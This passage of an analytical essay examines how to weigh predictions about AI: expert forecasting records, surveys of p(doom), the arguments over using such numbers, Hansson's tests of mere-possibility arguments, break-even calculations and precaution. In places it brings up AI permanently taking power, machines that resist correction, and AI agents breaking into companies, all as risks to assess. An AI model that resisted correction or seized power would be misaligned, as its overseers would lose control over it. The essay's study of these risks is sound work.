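The groups seem to differ, though some contain very few predictions. Most of the dates were still in the future, so we can't tell which group is most accurate. People may also go into AGI research because they believe that AGI is close. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of the same collection, found that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Anyone who knows the field mainly from interviews and headlines will therefore see earlier dates than most researchers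 would give.

### When expert judgement works

The psychologist James Shanteau found that how well experts perform depends more on the task than on the expert. Armstrong and colleagues apply his list of conditions to AI prediction. The table uses six of them to compare AI prediction with a railway dispatcher's estimates of delays.

| Experts tend to do well if | Estimating train delays | Dating human-level AI |
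|---|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | Within hours | Often not for decades |
| They do the same task repeatedly | Every day | The event happens once |
| They can divide the problem into parts | Yes, by stretch of line | Only partly |
| They can analyse it objectively | Yes, from recorded times | Mostly not |
| They have tools that help them decide | Yes | Few |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

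The worth of a stated date or probability depends most on whether the forecaster gets feedback. A train dispatcher who underestimates the delays from wet leaves will find out the same afternoon, but a researcher who predicts that AI will arrive in 2050 may retire before learning the date was wrong. Experience as an AI researcher therefore doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting when AI will arrive.

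Experts can predict better by breaking the problem into parts, or by turning their judgement into a simple model and using its answer instead of their own. The model may still depend on a guess. For example, some forecasters extend the trend in computer chips to the year when a computer will match the brain's processing power, and give that year as the date for AI. The trend is evidence for when such a computer will exist, but the claim that this much processing power is enough for AI rests only on the forecaster's judgement.

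### Dartmouth and Dreyfus, sixty years later

In 1955 four scientists proposed a two-month study of AI by ten men at Dartmouth College the following summer. They hoped to make machines use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer.

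Armstrong and colleagues think this plan would have seemed reasonable. The four who proposed it included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. They knew from experience what computers could do, and they divided the problem into sensible parts. Computers already did difficult calculations, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder. But Rochester's computer had only 73,728 bits of memory, enough for a few pages of text, so the plan assumed that most of what a human brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

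The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language. At the end of the essay, he claimed that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to consider non-digital machines.

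In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues judged against the Dartmouth group and largely in favour of Dreyfus, but those verdicts now need revising. Digital computers write fluent prose and usually work out what an ambiguous sentence means. They have solved research-level problems in mathematics, and AI companies use them to help develop new AI systems. The Dartmouth group was therefore right about much of what machines could do, though far too optimistic about how soon. Dreyfus was right about the next few decades but underestimated what digital computers could eventually do. The Dartmouth group's success is still only partial, because they expected people to describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to copy it, whereas today's systems learn most of their abilities from data.

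A prediction without a deadline can look brilliant in 2014 and poor in 2026. To judge it fairly, people have to agree in advance on when to grade it.

### Kurzweil's score and his own marking

Ray Kurzweil did give deadlines. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge the 172 statements about 2009 in his 1999 book. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers worked through the statements in random order and made 531 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of a later group of volunteers' assessment of his predictions for 2019.

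| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Undecided | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Armstrong and colleagues consider it impressive that 42% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true, because many were quite specific. That is a matter of opinion, since 42% would be a terrible score for a list of safe bets, and nobody recorded in 1999 how likely each prediction seemed. His predictions for 2019 did much worse. For example, he expected telephone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake the caller for someone in the room.

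Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94%) and 127 of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his method, which was mostly to extend trends in computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgement. An expert who believes that nearly all of his predictions came true has little reason to correct the ones that didn't. So when a forecaster cites a good record, it is worth checking who assessed it.

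### Errors in both directions

Recent experience doesn't support adding a few decades to every date, though the Dartmouth and Kurzweil predictions might suggest it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. Forecasts on the website Metaculus and estimates based on computing power have also moved earlier over the past several years. If the newer dates are closer to the truth, many experts had been predicting dates that were too late.

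The 2023 survey also shows that a date is hard to interpret without the exact question, because answers depend heavily on wording. The same researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after their median date for machines being able to outperform people at every task. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but adoption alone seems unlikely to take 69 years. Rewording a single question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

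Forecasts about particular tests have also been wrong in both directions. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners with AI would succeed in the virus trial, but others may have underestimated how soon AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

People can also begin to check Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard forecasting questions, which cover much more than geopolitics. The prediction may still prove right, because matching people isn't the same as meaningfully outperforming them, but it looks much less certain than it did in April 2025.

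### The spread of p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates vary widely, partly because people mean different things by catastrophe.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and disease, so they are not estimates of p(doom).

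The Irish Times cites a study in which 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century and a 0.38% chance that it would kill everybody. It contrasts these figures with the 30.5% chance that nine expert forecasters gave in 2023 of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

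Researchers in the field disagree just as widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and another quarter answered 25% or more. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave a figure above 10% within a decade. That month, Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

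Two newer projects cover disasters at several levels of severity, from moderate to enormous. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems make the forecasts. Harford reports that they give AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. The other is a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists were asked for separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030.

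| What the median expert was asked about | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| One AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | | 62% | |

The same experts can sound complacent or terrified depending on which of their estimates a journalist quotes. For example, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 types of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a software failure that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody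 would count. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions".

The period a probability covers matters too. If the danger is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and would add up to about 54% by 2100. Carlsmith's original 5% by 2070 is about 0.1% a year, so the annual risks differ about tenfold even though the stated figures look fairly close. The Irish Times gave the chance of everyone dying by 2030 as more than 10%, although Hubinger had written "within the next decade". At a steady rate, 10% over ten years is only about 4% over four. The danger might not be steady, since it could be concentrated in the years just after somebody builds a sufficiently capable system.

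The figures still disagree when put on the same scale. In the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, the writer complains that even forecasts that combine many people's estimates differ more than tenfold. The writer trusts none of them and offers a personal estimate of 50%, but calls it poorly thought out.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before worrying about the number. They made this argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and published it again in October 2026 because they found the newer estimates no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting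 in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. The first is induction from past cases. A car insurer can look up accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by perhaps 20% if it picked a different set of drivers. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

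The second is deduction from a reliable theory. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can do something similar with asteroids, which obey well-understood physical laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI and human societies will behave.

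That leaves subjective judgement, which can be trustworthy if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Superforecasters have such records, but on events that happen often enough to count hits and misses. Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower figure. It would take about 330 such questions without a single disaster to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and forecasts of extinction can't be usefully tested even once.

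AI as Normal Technology adds a political argument. When a government restricts the release of AI models, it burdens particular people and companies, and in a liberal democracy it owes them reasons they could accept. An expert's estimate of 10% is a weak reason if the expert can't explain why it isn't 1%.

This is a strong case against treating p(doom) as a measurement, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree. Their objection also applies to low estimates, so a minister who ignores the danger because superforecasters put its probability at 0.38% is relying on an estimate with no better basis than Hubinger's.

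### The case for stating them anyway

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against launching it in cold weather. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Like forecasters of AI risk, the engineers had no large statistical trials, and the paper argues that risk managers routinely have to rely on rough, disputed estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is only partly fair, because the engineers had evidence of seal damage from earlier flights, which is much closer to the predicted accident than anything we have for human extinction.

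Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. She works for Metaculus, which publishes forecasts, and acknowledges that this gives her a stake in the debate. She argues that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Someone can build a record by making forecasts such as a 25% chance of a specific event by 2031, but not by saying that AI "may soon pose grave dangers", because no outcome could prove that claim wrong.

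This works well for smaller events. The expert panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage will have an answer by 2050 at the latest, and perhaps much sooner. Harford suggests that we may also learn something about larger losses from losses of this size. Forecasters who predict these smaller events well will deserve more attention, though nobody knows how far skill at predicting accidents carries over to predicting the end of humanity.

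The same doubt applies to the AI systems behind the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. They may be excellent at ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. Researchers don't yet know how quickly the systems' skill declines as questions become less like those they have been shown to answer well.

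Probabilities also help people find disagreements that words like "unlikely" and "worrying" wouldn't reveal. The expert panel's median estimate for 2100 is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Two members who gave 2% and 10% might therefore agree about the danger of a given AI and differ only about how soon it will exist.

A number can distract people from a more useful question. Harford tells a story about a company that made mainframes, the large computers that businesses once relied on. The company carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners had not thought seriously about whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, people who argue over whether p(doom) is 5% or 15% may never ask which failure would cause the disaster.

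Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but notes that analysts can express uncertainty in other ways. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who wrote a book on prediction, is more dismissive. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our desires, and she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that forecasters are clueless. Yet she also writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

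It seems best to treat a stated p(doom) as a record of what somebody believes. It becomes useful when it comes with a defined event, a deadline and reasons that others can examine.

### Who states the probability of utopia?

Hardly anyone states a probability of utopia. Amodei didn't, and nothing comparable to the tournaments on catastrophe has tested predictions as hopeful as his. The survey of economists covered growth and well-being, but not the end of most disease. The Forecasting Research Institute promised in its report on the dangers of AI that its next survey would cover the benefits.

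Subtracting p(doom) from 100% gives the chance of avoiding doom, not the chance of utopia. By Carlsmith's figures from 2021, about 95 futures out of 100 avoid the catastrophe he describes, but in 35 of those nobody builds the necessary AI by 2070, and many of the others could turn out quite ordinary. Similarly, when 48.5% of researchers told Cybernews that they expected AI to be good for humanity, that figure was the share who held this view, not the probability they gave to a good outcome.

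This gap is odd, because hopeful forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, which no one would survive to confirm. Kurzweil, an optimist who wrote down what he expected and when, probably has the closest thing to a tested record. His scores of 42% and 24% are a reason for caution about detailed hopeful predictions, though most of his predictions concerned computers and everyday gadgets, and one person's record can't represent everyone's.

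Forecasters could treat hopes as the expert panel treats fears, by asking about a series of increasingly ambitious events. A less ambitious one might be that by 2035 regulators approve a drug, designed mainly by AI, that halves deaths from a common disease. A more ambitious one might be that by 2050 the worldwide death rate from cancer falls by 90%. Anyone who gives the second event a higher probability than the first would need to explain why, and by 2035 we would start to learn which optimists to trust.

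### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some forecasters give a detailed argument for their number. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that such a number is the probability of the event only if the argument is sound. The theory behind the argument could be false, the model could omit something important, or the calculation could contain a mistake. The error in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts was a calculation mistake, and these two careful researchers published it twice.

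The full probability has to cover both possibilities:

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. There is a 1% chance that their argument has a flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.000011

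That is about 11 in a million, eleven times the scientists' figure of one in a million. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw in their calculation, so lowering their figure to one in a billion would barely reduce it.

| Chance of a flaw | Total risk if a flaw means 1 in 1,000 | Total risk if a flaw means 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
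| 1% | 11 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 1 in a million |

The last column shows that a flaw doesn't automatically make an event more likely. A bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano as putting the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. If the chance of a flaw were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a thousand, the total would be one in a trillion, which is tiny but still 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure. The physicists may well have been right that the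 collider was safe, but the chance of a mistake in their reasoning limits how small a risk they can credibly claim.

For AI, the formula is a reason to doubt extreme confidence of either kind. Suppose someone argues that extinction is 95% likely. A reader who sees a 40% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% without it, should estimate 59% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%). If someone argues that AI is 90% likely to end most disease, a reader who sees a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, and would say 10% without it, should estimate 50%. Someone who claims that the risk from AI is one in a million has the same problem as the physicists, and relies on a much less well-tested theory.

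The formula requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and that estimate is usually a guess. The guess matters even when the argument gives a middling probability, such as Carlsmith's 5%. If there is a 30% chance that his argument is flawed, and the risk in that case could range from 0.1% to 30%, the total risk could be about 3.5% to 12.5%.

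## Deciding which predictions merit attention

A minister who hears that a risk lies between 3.5% and 12.5% still has to decide whether to act. Her budget and her officials' time are limited, so whatever she spends on one prediction, hopeful or grim, she can't spend on another. She therefore needs to know how much a response would achieve as well as how likely the prediction is to come true.

### When an "if" becomes a "now"

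Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, uses the phrase "foreshortening of the conditional" for treating a possibility as an emergency without new evidence that it will happen. He was writing about technologies that might one day give people new senses or endless life. In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if scientists could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will achieve this soon is already an accomplice to murder.

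Predictions about AI can lose their qualifiers in the same way. "If powerful AI arrives and works as intended, it could cure most cancers" becomes "every month of delay kills cancer patients". "If AI systems escape human control, everyone could die" becomes "we have a few years to live". Neither Amodei nor Carlsmith drops the qualifiers, but somebody who repeats their predictions from memory easily could.

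People can also drop the "if" from a prediction by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices conveyed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. But two measurements can't show whether the speed was growing by a fixed amount or a fixed multiple. If the devices gained another 38 bits every four years, they would reach 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If they became 20 times as fast every four years, they would overtake speech by about 2013. The prediction for 2020 was too optimistic but not absurd, since in 2023 researchers reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts at speech into more than 60 words of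 text a minute.

Nordmann mainly objects that speculation uses up ethical concern, which he calls a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that might read minds, doctors were already treating tremors and depression with deep-brain stimulation, which can also alter a patient's mood. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), agrees that personality changes deserve study but adds that unwanted ones seem rare in current treatments. The equivalent problems for AI, which people can work on without a theory of superintelligence, include agents that break into real companies and computer code that no person has reviewed.

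Nordmann thinks people handled global warming better. They first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann is less convincing about AI itself. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that we don't have to take something seriously just because we can't be sure it is impossible. His logic was right, but intelligent machines by the 2050s seem much less far-fetched now than they did to him, and someone who began studying the possibility in 2006 would not have wasted their time.

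The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She thought that ethicists should concentrate on whatever does the most good, whether or not it is speculative, and that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is still the best choice. Her example, which Hansson quotes, was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, which had led to a lawsuit. Hansson points out that particles from space with as much energy or more hit the Earth all the time, which is a major reason to drop that fear. Some other unlikely event might still be worth preparing for, but anybody can describe a terrible event, so people need a way to choose among them.

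### Arguments from mere possibility

The friend's first warning about cigarettes was a mere possibility argument. Hansson gives such arguments two forms:

| Negative form | Positive form |
|---|---|
| A can lead to B. | A can lead to B. |
| B should not happen. | B should happen. |
| So people should not do A. | So people should do A. |

If the mere possibility that very capable AI would cause human extinction is enough to conclude that people should not build it, then the mere possibility that it would end most disease is enough to conclude that they should. Logic rules out neither outcome, so anyone who relies on arguments of this kind has to accept both conclusions.

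Such an argument can still be sensible. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger. Someone warns him it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should put the pistol down, because he would lose only a moment's amusement by heeding the warning.

Few decisions are so one-sided. Almost any action could start a quarrel that grows into a war. A new medicine could have fatal side effects that doctors discover only after years of use, but without it people could die of the disease. Our commuter might avoid the 8:10 because it could crash, but the bus could crash too, and if she stays at home the boiler could explode. Nobody can list every such possibility, so people tend to discuss the ones someone has already mentioned or the ones that suit their side. Hansson thinks this selection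 is especially likely to be biased when only one side of a dispute has passionate or well-funded supporters.

Science can remove some of these possibilities. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and kill everything. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is harder to disprove completely, because nobody can show that the vaccine has never contributed to any case. But studies have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Hansson notes that it is just as possible for the vaccine to protect against autism, or for strawberry ice cream to cause it.

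### Two tests

Hansson proposes two tests for the arguments that remain. In the test of alternative effects, people look for an opposite result of the same action. The original argument fails if that result is at least as plausible and important. For example, brain implants might allow one person to control another, but they might also help disabled people move again. If both results matter equally, the two arguments together give no reason for or against the implants.

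The test of alternative causes is to check whether a predicted result is just as plausible without the action. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful technology might do that, including whichever one received the funding instead. Supporters hoped that nanotechnology would desalinate seawater cheaply. But biotechnology might do that first, so unless somebody can outline how nanotechnology would do it, the hope is only a reason to support research in general.

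One hopeful argument is that people should build powerful AI as fast as possible because it can end most disease. But the same AI might permanently take power from humanity. The evidence for both full predictions is speculative, and most people would probably care about a permanent loss of power at least as much as about getting cures sooner. The argument for maximum speed therefore fails the test of alternative effects. It does better on the test of alternative causes, because although ordinary research or specialised AI tools could eventually defeat many of the same diseases, Amodei claims that powerful AI would do it much faster, and he outlines how.

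The grim argument is that people should permanently stop developing advanced AI because it could take power from humanity. Stopping would also mean giving up possible cures. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If powerful AI had a 7% chance of cutting those deaths by 95%, each year's delay would result in 665,000 additional deaths on average (10 million × 95% × 7%). The 7% is the lowest of the earlier illustrative figures for the hopeful prediction. The mere possibility of disaster is therefore not enough to justify a permanent halt. Its supporters have to argue that the disaster is likelier than the cures, or that permanently losing power is much worse than going without them.

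The grim argument passes the test of alternative causes. A nuclear war or a dictatorship could also leave most people powerless, but machines that resist correction are a danger specific to AI. Warnings about biological weapons do less well on this test, because beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial who had only the internet performed about as well as those who also had AI.

Modest proposals pass both tests more easily than sweeping ones. If a company tested its AI agents only on computers with no connection to the outside world, that might prevent another break-in and would delay few cures. The tests also apply to warnings about drastic regulation, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's. Having no rule could backfire too, so Narayanan and Kapoor need to explain why a rule that backfires is the greater danger.

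### Hansson's five steps

In 2011 Hansson made these tests part of a longer procedure. He thought that attempts to predict the effects of new technologies had failed, and that people should compare several possible futures instead:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make them more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
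5. Imagine looking back on the decision from each possible future.

He judges seriousness by three signs. If something is new, experience is a poor guide to it. If its effects have no limit in space or time, people can't contain a mistake or wait for it to pass. If it interferes with a complex system, such as an ecosystem or an economy, a small change may have large and unexpected effects.

| Sign | Hopeful example | Grim example | Moderate example |
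|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Partly: new drugs are familiar, but a century of them in a decade is not | Yes: no earlier machine has planned against the people trying to correct it | Mostly no: people have adapted to electricity and computers |
| No limit in space or time | Partly: cures could spread everywhere, but regulators can withdraw a bad drug | Yes: the loss is worldwide and permanent | No: people can correct mistakes as they go |
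| Interference with complex systems | Yes: human bodies, and societies in which people live much longer | Yes: economies, governments and armies | Yes, but over decades |

The grim example has all three signs, which make it very serious if true but no more likely to be true. Polywater also had all three, so the scientific check comes before judging seriousness.

The last step, called hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine how the future might turn out and, in each case, judge the decision by what the decision-maker knew when making it and by the values they hold now. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If the building closes without a fire, he can still defend his decision, because he couldn't have known there would be no fire. If the building burns down, he may wish he had bought a sprinkler system, but he can defend not buying one if a fire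 was unlikely and he needed the money elsewhere. This differs from trying to avoid regret, since people can regret a decision that was right at the time.

For each option, people look for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. They then choose an option they could defend in every future or, if there isn't one, the one whose worst case is least bad.

| Option today | Future in which it is hardest to defend | What people would have to admit |
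|---|---|---|
| Build AI as fast as possible | AI takes power for good | They had seen agents break into companies and did not slow down |
| Stop for good | Scientists find that AI could have been safe | They let people die of diseases that AI might have cured, and never tried to make it safe |
| Continue, with independent tests and the means to stop | AI passes the tests and then takes power | They knew that the tests could miss something |

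Many people will find the third option the easiest to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably wouldn't, because if present methods lead almost certainly to disaster, tests that might miss the danger are little better than no tests. People who follow the same procedure can reach different answers if they disagree about how good the tests are. The exercise works even for the worst of these futures, which may leave nobody to look back, because people imagine looking back in advance.

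### The break-even probability

Some claims get this far without a reliable probability. People can still ask how likely the event would have to be for a particular response to be worth its cost. The response pays if the chance of the event, multiplied by the stake and by the share of the stake that the response changes, is greater than the cost. So:

break-even probability = cost of the response ÷ (size of the stake × share the response changes)

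Suppose our commuter is taking the train to the airport and would lose $200 if she missed her flight. For $10 she can buy a backup coach ticket, which would give her a 50% chance of arriving in time if the train doesn't run. Her break-even probability is 10 ÷ (200 × 0.5) = 10%. On an ordinary day the operator cancels the train 2.5% of the time, so she shouldn't buy the ticket. If there has been a storm and the platform is empty, there is a 25% chance that the line is closed, so she should buy it. She would make the same decision at 20% or 30%.

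Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on independent tests of AI systems. The disaster it fears would cost $10 trillion, and the tests would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing it. If the disaster were otherwise certain, the tests would save $100 billion on average. They cost 1% of that, so they are worth the money if the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening without them.

| Cost | Stake | Share the response changes | Break-even probability |
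|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 1% |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 10% |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 100% |

Anyone who accepts this calculation for dangers should also accept it for benefits. If AI could bring medical progress worth $10 trillion, and $1 billion of extra capacity for clinical trials would secure 1% of that value, the spending breaks even if the progress has a 1% chance of happening.

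These figures are only illustrations, but they show that a disagreement about probability matters when the break-even probability falls between the two estimates. At a break-even probability of 1%, someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% and someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of over 10% should both pay for the tests. If the tests would prevent only 0.1% of the loss, the break-even probability is 10%, and only the second should pay. The share of the loss that tests would prevent is usually the hardest figure to defend, since nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys.

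A response can also do harm. Suppose the tests delay some cures, reducing by 0.5% a $10 trillion benefit that has a 10% chance of arriving. That adds an expected cost of $5 billion and raises the break-even probability from 1% to 6%.

It is wise to allow for experts' mistakes. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) notes that experts have been wrong before, so people who rely on their probabilities are still deciding under uncertainty unless they are sure the figures are right. In *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, Hansson (2016) gives an example from nuclear power. An influential 1975 report predicted one meltdown in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 such years there had been ten, or one in every 1,500, about 13 times the predicted rate. A safety measure that would break even if there were one meltdown in every 10,000 reactor years would have looked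 wasteful at the predicted rate, even though its benefits at the actual rate would have far exceeded its cost.

The formula also leaves out who bears the risk. It gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people the same weight as one certain death, whether or not those people accepted the risk. A company that profits from a risky system and the public that would suffer from an accident may reasonably disagree about a response that only just breaks even.

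### When the stake has no limit

In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $50, and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) that he will pay, so he promises $100 quadrillion. His offer is then worth $100 on average, and by the break-even formula you should hand over the wallet. If you decide he is a thousand times less likely to pay, he can promise a thousand times more. The name refers to the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a chance of infinite happiness makes it worth betting that God exists.

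Someone who fears AI can multiply a tiny chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. A supporter of AI can do the same with a tiny chance of trillions of blissful lives. This reasoning implies that people should both stop AI and build it, whatever the consequences, so these are still arguments from mere possibility, even though they use numbers.

Ignoring tiny chances doesn't fully solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three properties that are hard to accept. Suppose a doctor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. The gamble seems better. A 98% chance of saving 100,000 seems better still, and she can keep accepting a slightly lower chance of saving ten times as many. After 1,000 steps, her chance of saving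 anyone is about 1 in 23,000.

If she accepts every step and therefore prefers the last gamble to the certain rescue, she is reckless. If she refuses a step, she is timid, because she gives up an enormous gain to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. If she accepts every step but still prefers the certain rescue to the last gamble, her preferences are circular.

A practical compromise is to use the break-even formula only for claims that are plausible, not just possible, and to count only people alive today. This policy is timid and could lead people to neglect a real danger, but without some such limit, anyone could win an argument by naming a larger number.

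Carlsmith's argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, because 5% isn't a tiny chance and the argument doesn't need an infinite stake. Critics who think his 5% is baseless should challenge his reasons for it. But a response to the danger can still depend on a tiny probability. A donor who gives $100 in the hope of removing a trillionth of the danger has only a minute chance of making a difference, even if the danger is large.

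### What precaution adds

Precaution doesn't require a probability. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applying it therefore means considering whether people could undo a mistake. A government couldn't undo the release of an AI system that permanently took power, whereas if it wrongly delayed a useful system, it could still release it a year later, though that wouldn't help anyone who died in the meantime.

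Precaution taken to extremes would forbid almost everything. Hansson cites an example from Michael King and his colleagues, who accept that a newly made chemical could conceivably destroy the ozone layer, but say that banning all chemical synthesis for that reason "would be ridiculous". Such a ban would end the development of new medicines. So a precaution, like a break-even calculation, should start from a plausible danger.

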